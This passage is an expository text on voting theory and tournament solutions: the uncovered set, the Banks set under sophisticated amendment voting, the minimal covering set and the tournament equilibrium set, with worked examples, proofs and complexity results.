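In the 1980 paper, Miller also used covering to analyze competition between two parties. Suppose each party chooses a platform, and the one preferred by a majority wins the election. If platform *x* covers *y*, a party that cares only about winning has no reason to offer *y*. Platform *x* beats every third platform that *y* beats. It also wins against *y*, where *y* would tie, and ties against *x*, where *y* would lose. In the five-option example, a party would do at least as well with *a* as with *e* whatever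 its rival offered, and better if the rival offered *a*, *c* or *e*.

This argument is strongest when the parties choose without knowing each other's platforms. If a challenger knows the incumbent is committed to *b*, *e* wins as surely as *a* does, and the challenger may prefer *e* for other reasons.

Political scientists often represent policies as points on a plane and assume that each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal point. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if no policy beats all the others, the top cycle generally contains every point, however extreme. In 1986 he showed that the uncovered set is much more limited.

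McKelvey's bound uses **median lines**. A line is a median line if each side, counting the line itself, contains at least half of the voters' ideal points. If all the median lines pass through one point, no policy beats that point. Usually no such point exists. The **yolk** is the smallest circle that meets every median line. McKelvey proved that every uncovered policy is within 4*r* of the yolk's center, where *r* is the yolk's radius.

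The proof uses the fact that *x* beats *y* if *x* is closer to the center than *y* is by more than 2*r*. The line halfway between *x* and *y*, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the voters who prefer *x* from those who prefer *y*. Since *x* is closer to the center by more than 2*r*, the center is on *x*'s side of this line and more than *r* from it. The parallel median line passes within *r* of the center, so it is also on *x*'s side. A majority of voters are on the median line or beyond it, so they prefer *x*.

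The center covers any policy *y* that is more than 4*r* away from it. The center beats every policy more than 2*r* away, including *y*. Any policy that *y* beats must also be more than 2*r* from the center, since otherwise it would be closer to the center than *y* by more than 2*r* and would beat *y*. The center therefore beats every policy that *y* beats.

The yolk tends to shrink as the number of voters grows, and when it is small, the bound keeps the uncovered set close to the middle of the electorate. The actual set may be smaller than the bound allows. Researchers have since tested the prediction in laboratory committees.

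### Removing a rejected option can change the answer

Removing an option that a rule rejects should not change which of the remaining options it chooses. The uncovered set fails this test. In the five-option example, it rejects *e* and keeps *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. But once *e* is gone, *b* covers *c*, because *b* beats *c* and *c*'s only remaining win is over *d*, which *b* also beats. Applying the rule again leaves *a*, *b* and *d*, a three-way cycle that the rule can't reduce further.

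This is because *c* can reach *b* only through *e*, the only option that *c* beats and that beats *b*. Someone who supports *c* could therefore nominate *e* just to keep *c* in the choice set, even though the rule would never choose *e*.

*e*'s win over *b* may still be evidence about *b*, whether or not the group would choose *e*. The bound on total distance gives this some support. If voters prefer options closer to them, the path from *c* through *e* to *b* shows that *c*'s total distance from the voters is at most five times *b*'s, even after *e* is removed. This limits how much worse *c* can be than *b*, but it doesn't explain why the group should keep *c* when *b* beats it and does at least as well against every other option still under consideration.

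Applying the rule repeatedly until nothing changes would remove *c*, and the remaining options would keep the cost guarantee because they were all already uncovered. However, Brandt and colleagues warn that repeating a rule in this way often violates **monotonicity**, the requirement that a chosen option stay chosen when it gains wins and nothing else changes. The uncovered set itself is monotonic. The minimal covering set is also monotonic, and applying it again to its own result removes nothing more.

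### Covering when options tie

When there are no ties, *x* beats everything that *y* beats exactly when everything that beats *x* also beats *y*. With ties, one condition can hold without the other, and covering can be defined in several ways. *Alternate Definitions of the Uncovered Set and Their Implications* notes that researchers often use these definitions interchangeably. The three most common ones all require *x* to beat *y* but differ in their other requirements. In the table, each step in a path may be a win or a tie unless otherwise stated.

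| Version | *x* covers *y* if *x* beats *y* and | An uncovered option reaches each rival by a win, a tie, or a two-step path with |
|---|---|---|
| Bordes | *x* beats everything that *y* beats | a win in the first step |
| Gillies | everything that beats *x* also beats *y* | a win in the second step |
| McKelvey | both conditions hold | a win in at least one step |

The three versions can all give different answers with only four voters. Suppose a second voter with the ranking *abc* joins Condorcet's three voters, whose rankings are *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Now *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, each by three votes to one, while *a* and *c* tie. Under the Bordes version, *b* covers *c* because *c* beats nothing, but *a* does not cover *b* because *a* only ties with *c*, so *a* and *b* are uncovered. Under the Gillies version, *a* covers *b* because nothing beats *a*, but *b* does not cover *c*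 because *a* beats *b* and only ties with *c*, so *a* and *c* are uncovered. Under the McKelvey version, all three options are uncovered.

The differences between the versions can matter less in practice. Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, studied how to assign houses to people by majority vote. People vote on whole assignments but care only about their own house, so ties are common. With five people and five houses, there are 120 assignments. They checked every combination of preferences, about nine million after removing those that differ only in labels. Under all three versions, the uncovered set most often contained two assignments. The Bordes and McKelvey versions gave nearly the same results, and the Gillies version was the smallest on average. The top cycle always contained one, two, 118, 119 or all 120 assignments.

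For a group that mainly wants to avoid Pareto-dominated options, the McKelvey version is the natural choice. Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein (2016) show in *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* that, even with ties, it is the largest set based on majority results alone that never contains such an option. It drops *q* in the earlier two-voter example with rankings *pqr* and *rpq*, where the Smith set kept *q* although both voters preferred *p*.

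*Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) lists still more definitions, and *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan 2011) adds one called **deep covering**. An option *x* deeply covers *y* only if *x* beats *y* and so does every option that beats or ties with *x*. This is harder to satisfy, so fewer options drop out. In the two-voter example, *q* stays because *r* ties with *p* but does not beat *q*. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) characterizes the Bordes and deep versions as the smallest rules that satisfy the same consistency condition but different requirements for three-option menus.

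The deep version keeps exactly the options that would be uncovered under at least one way of breaking the ties. Like the Smith set, it suits cases where a "tie" is a missing comparison. If the group has compared the options and found them tied, there is little reason to keep *q* when every voter prefers *p*.

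## Which options can win when strategic voters decide by a series of amendments?

The legislatures described earlier use the **amendment procedure**, in which they vote on two options and then put each winner against the next option. Parliamentary rules often produce such a sequence, as when an amended bill faces the original bill and the winner then faces the status quo.

As shown earlier, sincere voters can elect any member of the top cycle this way, given a suitable order. But sincere voting can be shortsighted. Suppose a majority prefers the status quo to a bill. If the bill wins the first vote, it will lose the second to the status quo, so a first-round vote for the bill is in effect a vote for the status quo. A voter who sees this will treat the first vote as a choice between the status quo and the amended bill.

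Robin Farquharson called this kind of voting **sophisticated** in *Theory of Voting* (1969). At each vote, sophisticated voters work out where each result would lead and support the one whose final outcome they prefer. To do this, they must know the order of the votes in advance and which option beats which.

### Working backward from the last vote

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published a simple rule in 1984 for finding the option that sophisticated voters elect.

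1. Start with the option that enters last. It takes over first.
2. Go back through the order one option at a time. An option takes over if it beats every option that has taken over so far.
3. The last option to take over wins.

Here is the rule applied to the five-option example when the options enter in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*.

| Option | Against those that have taken over | Takes over? |
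|---|---|---|
| *e* | none yet | yes |
| *d* | beats *e* | yes |
| *c* | beats *d* and *e* | yes |
| *b* | beats *c* and *d*, loses to *e* | no |
| *a* | beats *c* and *e*, loses to *d* | no |

Sophisticated voters therefore elect *c*. Sincere voters would elect *d*, because *a* beats *b* and *c* but then loses to *d*, which beats *e*.

The two kinds of voting differ when *c* enters. Suppose *a* has won the first vote. Bloc 1 ranks *a* first, but its members can see that *a* would later lose to *d*, which they rank fourth. So they vote for *c*, their third choice, and bloc 2 joins them because it ranks *c* first. If *b* had won the first vote, that would also have led to *d*, and the same two blocs would have elected *c*.

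To see why the rule always works, suppose an option *s* has survived so far. We will show that *s* wins in the end if it beats every later option that takes over, and that otherwise the rule's winner among the later options wins. This is true at the last vote. Now suppose it is true of all votes after the next one, in which *s* faces *x*, and let *w* be the rule's winner among the options that enter after *x*.

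- If *x* does not take over, a vote for *x* leads to *w*. A vote for *s* also leads to *w*, unless *s* beats everything that has taken over. In that case it leads to *s*, which a majority prefers to *w*.
- If *x* does take over, a vote for *x* leads to *x*. A vote for *s* leads either to *w*, which *x* beats, or to *s*, which then wins only if it also beats *x*.

Entering late is a disadvantage when voters are sophisticated. In a three-way cycle, sincere voters elect the option that enters last, while sophisticated voters elect the option that beats it. In general, with sophisticated voters, the last option to enter can win only if it is a Condorcet winner, since otherwise an option that beats it wins.

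### The Banks set

Each option that takes over beats all those that took over before it, so these options form a **transitive chain**, a set that majority preference orders without any cycle. No option outside the chain beats every member, because such an option would have taken over when its turn came. The winner is therefore at the top of a chain that no option can extend upward.

Conversely, any option at the top of such a chain can win. It wins when the order starts with all the options outside the chain and ends with the chain itself, from top to bottom. The members of the chain then take over one after another. Every other option loses to at least one of them, so none takes over from the top member.

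Banks (1985) proved this result in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*. The **Banks set** contains the top member of every transitive chain to which no further option can be added without creating a cycle. This definition rules out additions anywhere in the chain, while the argument above rules them out only at the top. The two conditions give the same set because adding options lower down leaves the top member in place.

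In the five-option example, the Banks set is *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

| Winner | Chain, from the top | An order that elects it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a*, *c*, *e* | *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*, *e* |
| *b* | *b*, *c*, *d* | *a*, *e*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| *c* | *c*, *d*, *e* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* |
| *d* | *d*, *a*, *e* | *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, *e* |

Strategic voters never elect *e*, whatever the order, because *e* beats only *b*, and *a* beats both *e* and *b*. With the order *c*, *a*, *d*, *b*, *e*, sincere voters elect *e*, but voters who look ahead elect *c*.

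The same reasoning excludes every covered option, because any option that covers *x* can be added above *x* in every chain that has *x* at the top. The Banks set therefore lies inside the uncovered set and never contains a Pareto-dominated option. In the earlier four-option example, sophisticated legislators voting in the order *x*, *z*, *y*, *w* would pass *z* instead of the Pareto-dominated *w*.

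If there is no Condorcet winner, the Banks set has at least three members. Suppose it had only one or two, and let *x* be the only member or the one that beats the other. When *x* is last in the order, neither *x* nor any option that loses to *x* can win, so the winner must be a third option, contradicting the assumption.

### How much power does the order give?

The person who sets the order has less power if the status quo must enter last. The status quo then takes over first, so any option that takes over later must beat it. In the five-option example, if *a* is the status quo, only *d* can take over from it, so every order elects *d*. Every order elects *a* if the status quo is *b* or *c*, and *b* if the status quo is *d*. The order matters only when *e* is the status quo, in which case *a*, *c* and *d* can each win.

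Members may also choose which proposals to put forward. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight*, consider a body in which anyone can propose an option before voting begins, and each new proposal enters the order ahead of the earlier ones. A new proposal changes the outcome only if it would replace the current one. Any proposal that would do so beats the current outcome, so a majority wants it added. Proposals therefore continue until no remaining option would replace the current outcome, and the final outcome belongs to the Banks set of the full menu even if members never propose some options. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton also find that the Banks set describes the equilibrium outcomes when the agenda is a strategic choice.

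The first proposal can still affect which option wins. Suppose *e* is the status quo and someone proposes *a*. A majority then wants to add *d*, which beats both *a* and *e*, and no later proposal can replace *d* as the winner. Someone who wants *a* to win should propose *c* first, because *a* is the only option that beats both *c* and *e*.

If members build an agenda this way without adding any useless proposals, sophisticated voters vote just as sincere ones would, so an observer could not tell from the votes alone whether the members were looking ahead. With *c*, *d* and *e* on the agenda, for example, *c* beats *d* and then beats *e*.

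### An uncovered option that cannot win

Miller showed in 1980 that sophisticated voters always elect an uncovered option. Banks found that some uncovered options cannot win under any order, and gave an example with nine options. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven. The letters in this table do not refer to the options in the five-option example.

| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *d*, *f*, *g* |
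| *b* | *c*, *d*, *e*, *g* |
| *c* | *a*, *d*, *e*, *f* |
| *d* | *e*, *f*, *g* |
| *e* | *a*, *f* |
| *f* | *b*, *g* |
| *g* | *c*, *e* |

Option *d* is uncovered because it beats *e*, *f* and *g*, which beat *a*, *b* and *c* respectively. To win, it needs a chain that none of *a*, *b* and *c* can extend. Among the options *d* beats, only *e* beats *a*, only *f* beats *b*, and only *g* beats *c*, so the chain would need all three. But *e* beats *f*, *f* beats *g*, and *g* beats *e*, so a chain can contain at most two of them. Option *c* can extend the chain of *d*, *e* and *f*, *a* can extend that of *d*, *f* and *g*, and *b* can extend that of *d*, *g* and *e*.

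The Banks set is *a*, *b* and *c*. The other three options are covered: *c* covers *e*, *a* covers *f*, and *b* covers *g*.

*d* can be in the uncovered set with a different intermediate option against each rival, but it can be in the Banks set only if those intermediate options fit together in one chain. If *e* beat *g* instead of losing to it, *d*, *e*, *f* and *g* would form such a chain, and *d* could win.

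### Easy to find one member, hard to test a particular option

Applying the backward rule to the options, listed in any order, gives a member of the Banks set. Hudry pointed out in 2004 that this takes time proportional to the number of pairwise results.

Testing whether a particular option belongs is much harder. One failed attempt doesn't rule the option out, because another chain with the same option at the top might work, and the number of possible chains can grow exponentially with the number of options. Woeginger (2003) proved in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize* that the problem is **NP-complete**. A proposed chain is easy to check, but a fast method for deciding whether a suitable chain exists would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist.

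*Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2007) gives a simpler proof. It starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where a clause looks like "*p* or *q* or not *r*". The proof turns the formula into a tournament with an option *t* that belongs to the Banks set exactly when such an assignment exists.

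1. Each clause becomes a group of three options, one for each of its terms, and these form a cycle. A single separating option goes between each clause and the next and counts as a group of its own. Option *t* beats all of these options.
2. Each group has a blocker, which beats *t* and every option in the other groups but loses to its own group. A chain with *t* at the top must therefore include at least one member of every group, or that group's blocker could extend it.
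3. Options in earlier groups beat those in later groups, with one exception. If a term in one clause contradicts a term in an earlier clause, the later term beats the earlier one. The two terms then form a cycle with any separating option between them, so no chain with a member from every group can contain both.

A suitable chain therefore contains at least one term from every clause and no two terms that contradict each other, so making those terms true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula provides the terms for such a chain. The blockers have the same role as *a*, *b* and *c* in the seven-option example, where no single chain for *d* could stop all three.

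*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number of Voters* (2017) shows that deciding whether an option is in the Banks set remains hard with only five voters. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) shows that it is also hard to calculate how many pairwise results would have to change to remove a known member from the set. These are worst-case results for large numbers of options. A computer can easily check every chain when there are only five or ten.

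Brill (2012), in *Set-Valued Solution Concepts in Social Choice and Game Theory*, notes that a prediction of rational behavior is less plausible if nobody can compute it in reasonable time. I don't think this objection has much force here, because voters need only work out what will happen under the order they face, which is quick. The problem is hard for an agenda-setter who wants to know whether any order would elect a particular option.

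### Does being able to win make an option a good choice?

Banks's theorem applies to the amendment procedure, but which options can win depends on the procedure as well as the voters' foresight. Brandt and colleagues contrast the amendment procedure with the successive procedure, common in civil-law countries, in which a legislature votes on each option in turn and stops when it accepts one. Under the successive procedure, sophisticated voters can elect any member of the top cycle. If the legislators in the four-option example consider *w*, *y*, *z* and *x* in that order, they accept *w* at once, even though they all prefer *x* to *w*, because rejecting *w* would lead to *y*.

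*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that agendas in the US Congress are often not amendment agendas, and that the agenda has more influence on the outcome once other common types are allowed, even when voters are strategic.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that a group should choose from the Banks set. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, construct a tournament of 36 options in which each of the 27 members of the Banks set has 17 wins, while each of the other nine options has 19. Those nine make up the bipartisan set, a tournament solution based on competition between two parties. The number of wins is a crude measure, but in this example the options that can be elected all have below-average records, and no order of voting can elect any of the options with the most wins.

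Miller and colleagues offer a possible justification that does not depend on strategic voting. In their procedure, a committee adopts a new proposal only if a majority prefers it to the current decision and to every earlier one. This is the backward rule applied forward in time, so the committee has to remember earlier decisions rather than foresee later ones. In the five-option example, a committee that considers *e*, *d*, *c*, *b* and *a* in that order adopts *e*, then *d*, then *c*, and rejects *b* and *a*. The possible final decisions are again exactly the Banks set.

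The argument for this practice is that a committee shouldn't adopt something worse than a policy it has already improved on. The committee has to apply this test to majority preferences, not to each member's own preferences. If members supported only proposals they personally preferred to every earlier decision, the committee could reject a proposal even though a majority preferred it to each of those decisions.

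Thomas Schwartz objected that the committee should also compare new proposals with those it had already rejected, which would lead back to the top cycle. Miller and colleagues reply that past decisions may deserve special weight, particularly if the committee put them into effect for a time. That seems reasonable for a body revising a policy over several years, but less convincing for a group choosing once from a fixed set of options, because its earlier decisions then depend on an arbitrary order.

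Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, derives the Banks set from a condition that involves no order. **Strong retentiveness** requires that, for any option *s*, everything the rule chooses from the options that beat *s* must also be chosen from the full menu. The Banks set is the smallest tournament solution that satisfies this condition and includes the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

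The Banks set satisfies strong retentiveness because we can put *s* at the bottom of any suitable chain of options that beat *s*. Any option that could extend the longer chain would also have to beat *s*, so it could have extended the original chain. No smaller solution works. If a member *x* of the Banks set is not a Condorcet winner, and *s* is the bottom of its chain, then *x* is also in the Banks set of the smaller menu of options that beat *s*. Repeating this step eventually gives a menu on which *x* is a Condorcet winner. Any solution that works must choose *x* from that menu, and strong retentiveness then requires it to choose *x* from each larger menu in turn.

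Under this condition, every option *s*, however poor, can affect what the group may choose. In the five-option example, *c* qualifies only when *s* is *e*, because *a*, *c* and *d* all beat *e* and form a cycle. The Banks set, like the uncovered set, therefore includes *c* only because *e* is available, even though it excludes *e*.

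## Which smallest group of options can justify excluding every outsider?

A rejected option such as *e* can't keep *c* in the choice set if each excluded option is compared only with the options that are kept. A nonempty set is a **covering set** if, whenever any one outsider is added, some member covers that outsider in the enlarged set, meaning that the member beats both the outsider and every member the outsider beats.

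In the five-option example, *a*, *b* and *d* form a covering set. If *c* joins them, *b* covers it, because *c*'s win over *e* no longer counts. If *e* joins them, *a* covers it, as on the full menu.

The options *a*, *b* and *c* do not form a covering set, because none of them covers *d* when it joins them. Option *d* beats *a*. Both *b* and *c* beat *d*, but neither covers it because they lose to *a*, which *d* beats.

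A tournament can have several covering sets. The full menu is always one, since it has no outsiders. In the example, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* form another, and so do *a*, *b* and *d*. But a covering set can stop being one when options are added. If *e* joins *a*, *b* and *d*, *c*'s win over *e* again stops *b* from covering *c*. The **minimal covering set**, which the economist Bhaskar Dutta introduced in 1988, is the smallest covering set, which in the example is *a*, *b* and *d*.

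### Why there is only one smallest covering set

Dutta proved that every tournament has a covering set contained in all its other covering sets. This minimal covering set therefore consists of exactly the options that belong to every covering set. Dutta's proof uses induction on the number of options. A more direct proof shows that any two covering sets share at least one member and that their shared members also form a covering set.

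Suppose two covering sets *X* and *Y* had no member in common. Start with any option *s*₁ in *X*. Some member *s*₂ of *Y* covers *s*₁ when *s*₁ joins *Y*, some member *s*₃ of *X* covers *s*₂ when *s*₂ joins *X*, and so on. Each option in this sequence beats the one before it. It also beats all the earlier ones:

- *s*₃ beats *s*₁, because *s*₃ beats every member of *X* that *s*₂ beats. In the same way, *s*₄ beats *s*₂.
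- *s*₄ beats *s*₁. If *s*₁ beat *s*₄, then *s*₂ would beat *s*₄ too, because *s*₂ beats every member of *Y* that *s*₁ beats. But *s*₄ beats *s*₂.

Repeating these two arguments in turn extends the result to options any distance apart in the sequence. The infinite sequence therefore never repeats an option, which is impossible because the menu is finite.

The second part follows a more general argument by Brandt. Let *C* be the set of options that the covering sets *X* and *Y* share, and suppose *C* is not a covering set. Then some outsider *o* can join *C* without any member covering it. Let *Q* be the members of *C* that *o* beats. Let *X*\* be the members of *X* that beat everything in *Q*, and define *Y*\* in the same way.

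1. *X*\* and *Y*\* have no member in common. A common member would belong to *C* but not to *Q*, since it cannot beat itself. It would therefore beat *o* as well as everything in *Q*, and so cover *o*.
2. Neither is empty. The option *o* is outside at least one of the two covering sets, say *X*, so some member of *X* covers it and therefore belongs to *X*\*. That member is not in *Y*, so some member of *Y* covers it in turn and belongs to *Y*\*.
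3. Each member of *Y*\* is outside *X*, so some member of *X* covers it. This member of *X* also beats everything in *Q*, so it belongs to *X*\*. On a menu of just *X*\* and *Y*\*, then, *X*\* is a covering set, and so is *Y*\* by the same argument.

But the first part of the proof showed that any two covering sets share a member, so *C* must be a covering set.

### Why repeating the uncovered set is not enough

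The uncovered set is a covering set, because every option outside it is covered by some option inside it. The minimal covering set therefore lies inside the uncovered set, so it never contains a Pareto-dominated option.

If *B* is a covering set and *C* is a covering set on the menu *B*, then *C* is also a covering set on the full menu. Suppose *o* is outside *B*, and let *b* be a member of *B* that covers it. If *b* is in *C*, then *C* already has a member that covers *o*. Otherwise, some *c* in *C* covers *b*. Any other member of *C* that *o* beats also loses to *b*, and therefore to *c*. And *c* beats *o*, because if *o* beat *c*, then *b* would also beat *c*, which is impossible because *c* covers *b*.

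Removing excluded options therefore never changes the minimal covering set. Applying the uncovered set repeatedly also never removes members of the minimal covering set. In the five-option example, two applications leave exactly *a*, *b* and *d*. But repetition can stop before it reaches the minimal covering set, as it does with these six options.

| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| *p* | *q*, *s*, *u* |
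| *q* | *r*, *t*, *u* |
| *r* | *p*, *s*, *t* |
| *s* | *q*, *t* |
| *t* | *p*, *u* |
| *u* | *r*, *s* |

No option covers another on the full menu, so the uncovered set keeps all six however often the group applies it. Yet *p*, *q* and *r* form the minimal covering set, because each outsider is covered when it is added to these three alone. Of the three, *s* beats only *q*, and *p* beats both *s* and *q*, so *p* covers *s*. Similarly, *r* covers *t*, and *q* covers *u*. On the full menu, *p* fails to cover *s* only because *s* beats *t*, which beats *p*. Likewise, *r* fails to cover *t* only because *t* beats *u*, which beats *r*, and *q* fails to cover *u* only because *u* beats *s*, which beats *q*.

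The usual argument for testing *s*, *t* and *u* one at a time, even though they are uncovered only as a group, comes from the theory of stable sets that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s: an objection to excluding an option should count only if it relies on an option that is itself acceptable. A group that has rejected *t* has little reason to keep *s* because *s* beats *t*. This argument would be circular if *s*, *t* and *u* could exclude *p*, *q* and *r* in the same way, but they cannot. When *p* joins them, it beats *s* and *u* and loses only to *t*, which does not cover *p* because *t* loses to *s*.

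Dutta also characterized the minimal covering set, as Bordes did for the top cycle and Moulin for the uncovered set. In Brandt's version, it is the smallest tournament solution that meets two conditions. First, removing rejected options never changes the choice set. Second, if the rule rejects exactly one option, some other option covers it. Suppose we apply a rule that meets both conditions to its own choice set plus one rejected option. By the first condition, the rule still rejects only that option, so by the second, some member of the choice set covers it. This holds for every rejected option, so the choice set is a covering set and therefore contains the minimal one.

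### Other tests for outsiders

Brandt generalized Dutta's idea by using any tournament solution as the test. A set is **externally stable** under a given solution if the solution excludes each outsider when that outsider alone is added to the set. This defines a new tournament solution, which returns every option that belongs to at least one minimal externally stable set.

| Solution used as the test | An outsider stays out if | Smallest set | In the five-option example |
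|---|---|---|---|
| All options except one that loses to every other | it loses to every member | top cycle | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* |
| Uncovered set | some member covers it | minimal covering set | *a*, *b*, *d* |
| Banks set | for every chain with it at the top, some member beats the whole chain | **minimal extending set** | *a*, *b*, *d* |

In the example, the Banks test excludes *c* because *b* beats both members of the chain *c*, *d*. It excludes *e* because *a* beats both members of the chain *e*, *b*.

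A test that rejects more outsiders makes more sets externally stable, so the smallest stable set can shrink, provided there is only one minimal set. With Copeland's rule as the test, some tournaments have more than one.

Brandt conjectured that every tournament has exactly one minimal extending set. If so, that set would lie inside both the Banks set and the minimal covering set. Unlike the minimal covering set, it could also exclude options when every option has the same number of wins.

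### The tournament equilibrium set

Thomas Schwartz had made a similar conjecture in 1990 about another tournament solution. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026) describes the solution's guiding idea as giving more weight to a loss against a strong option than to a loss against a weak one. To identify the serious challengers to *y*, Schwartz applies the same rule to the menu of options that beat *y*. This menu is always smaller, since it leaves out *y*, so the process eventually ends.

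A nonempty set is **retentive** if it contains all the serious challengers of each of its members. The **tournament equilibrium set** is the union of all minimal retentive sets, meaning those that contain no smaller retentive set.

| Option | Loses to | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *d* | *d* |
| *b* | *a*, *e* | *a* |
| *c* | *a*, *b* | *a* |
| *d* | *b*, *c* | *b* |
| *e* | *a*, *c*, *d* | *a*, *c*, *d* |

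A retentive set that contains *a* must also contain *d*, and therefore *b*, and these three options form a retentive set. Any retentive set containing *c* or *e* must also contain *a*, so *a*, *b* and *d* form the only minimal retentive set. Option *c* beats *d* but isn't a serious challenger, because *b* beats both *c* and *d*.

The definition is less arbitrary than it may look, because many starting points lead to it. One can start with any tournament solution, use it to identify serious challengers, and form a new solution from the minimal retentive sets. Dickey and Terzoglou note that, on a menu of *m* options, repeating this step at most *m*/2 times produces the tournament equilibrium set.

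Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has only one minimal retentive set. Later work showed that the tournament equilibrium set has several desirable properties, including monotonicity, if and only if this conjecture is true. Brandt showed that Schwartz's conjecture also implies a conjecture of his own.

### How both conjectures failed

*A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz* (Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues, 2011) refuted both conjectures with a single argument. The argument uses a tournament with two groups of options, *A* and *B*. For every transitive chain in either group, some option in the other group beats every option in the chain.

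1. Put 32,768 options in *A*, with results that allow no chain of more than 30. Such results exist because, if coin tosses decided every contest, the expected number of chains of 31 would be less than one.
2. For each chain in *A*, add an option to *B* that beats the members of that chain and loses to the rest of *A*. This takes at most 2⁴⁵⁰ options, or about 3 × 10¹³⁵.
3. Choose the results within *B* so that no chain there has more than 900 members, which is possible for the same reason. Each member of *B* beats at most 30 members of *A*, so a chain in *B* beats at most 27,000 between them. That leaves some member of *A* that beats the whole chain.

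Suppose we add a second copy of this tournament, with groups *A*′ and *B*′, so that *A*′ beats *A*, *B*′ beats *B*, *A* beats *B*′, and *B* beats *A*′. Each copy is then externally stable under the Banks test. For example, if an option from *A*′ joins the first copy, it beats only members of *A*, so the rest of any chain with it at the top lies in *A*. Some member of *B* beats all of those options and the newcomer. The other cases work the same way. The two copies share no options, so there cannot be a single smallest extending set.

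The combined tournament has about 10¹³⁶ options. The proof shows that suitable results exist without specifying them.

Two years later, *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) gave an explicit counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture. The counterexample has two groups of twelve options with the same internal results. Each group is divided into halves that beat and lose to the other group's halves in the pattern just described. Every option's serious challengers belong to its own group, so each group is retentive, and the tournament equilibrium set contains all 24 options.

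*On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) explains how a computer search led to this counterexample. The search found a tournament of thirteen options in which the rule rejects one option and still rejects it when all its results are reversed. The counterexample uses two copies of the other twelve options. It does not refute the conjecture about minimal extending sets, for which the only known counterexample is still the enormous one.

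### Do such rare failures matter?

The failures are rare. Before 2011, researchers had checked every tournament of up to twelve options and billions of random ones of up to fifty without finding a counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture. Yang's *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2016) confirmed the conjecture for every tournament of up to fourteen options. Brandt and colleagues say the tournament equilibrium set arguably has the desired properties for all practical purposes.

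Dickey and Terzoglou provide a more useful guarantee, because a group can check whether it applies to its own menu. They prove that there is only one minimal retentive set whenever some option loses to at most four others. This covers every menu of up to ten options. Ten options have 45 losses between them, an average of 4.5 each, so at least one option has four or fewer. The result also covers much longer menus if one option loses at most four contests.

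The evidence for the minimal extending set is weaker. According to *Minimal extending sets in tournaments* (2017), it can violate monotonicity and several other standard properties, but these properties hold in every tournament of up to twelve options and in all the random ones researchers tried. The first counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture had 10¹³⁶ options, more than any group will ever choose among, but within two years researchers found one with 24, which billions of random trials had missed. Random trials can therefore give good evidence that a failure is unlikely while giving little evidence that no small one exists.

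A committee choosing among only a few options therefore has little reason to worry. But a group adopting a rule for all future choices can instead use the minimal covering set, which has a proven guarantee but sometimes keeps more options.

Computation is the more serious obstacle. Dickey and Terzoglou show that testing whether an option belongs to the tournament equilibrium set is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every menu drawn from the tournament has a single minimal retentive set, so the failure of Schwartz's conjecture isn't what makes it hard. Testing membership in the minimal extending set is also hard, even with only seven voters.

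### Growing the minimal covering set

The minimal covering set is much easier to find, although checking every subset would take far too long when there are many options. Brandt and Fischer, in *Computing the Minimal Covering Set*, gave the first algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the number of options. The algorithm starts from the bipartisan set, which always lies inside the minimal covering set and which linear programming can find quickly.

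1. Let *B* be the bipartisan set of the full menu.
2. Add each outsider to *B* on its own, and let *C* be the outsiders that no member of *B* covers.
3. If *C* is empty, stop. Otherwise, add the bipartisan set of *C* to *B* and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, *B* is a covering set. If the algorithm has added only members of the minimal covering set *M*, then *B* must be *M*. To see that every addition belongs to *M*, suppose *B* lies inside *M*, and take any *x* in *C* outside *M*. Some *y* in *M* covers *x*. This *y* cannot be in *B*, because no member of *B* covers *x*. No *z* in *B* covers *y* either, since *z* would then cover *x* as well. So *y* is in *C*. The members of *M* in *C* therefore form a covering set on the menu *C*, so they include the minimal covering set of *C*, which contains the bipartisan set of *C*. Each round adds at least one option, so there are never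 more rounds than options.

In the five-option example, the bipartisan set is already *a*, *b* and *d*, so the algorithm stops without adding anything. It does have to add an option in the following case. Five options are arranged in a circle so that each beats the next two clockwise, and a sixth option beats the first and third but loses to the other three. The bipartisan set contains only the five in the circle. But no option beats both the first and the third, so none covers the sixth. The algorithm therefore adds it, and the minimal covering set contains all six.

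The algorithm also works with ties if the group uses the McKelvey version of covering. For the Bordes and Gillies versions, Brandt and Fischer show that no fast algorithm exists unless NP-complete problems also have fast algorithms.

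## What would two competing parties offer, and what lottery follows from it?

Suppose two parties each choose one option as a platform, without knowing what the other will choose. The party whose option beats its rival's gains a point, and the rival loses one. If both choose the same option, neither scores. This is the **tournament game**, and the scores depend only on which option beats which.

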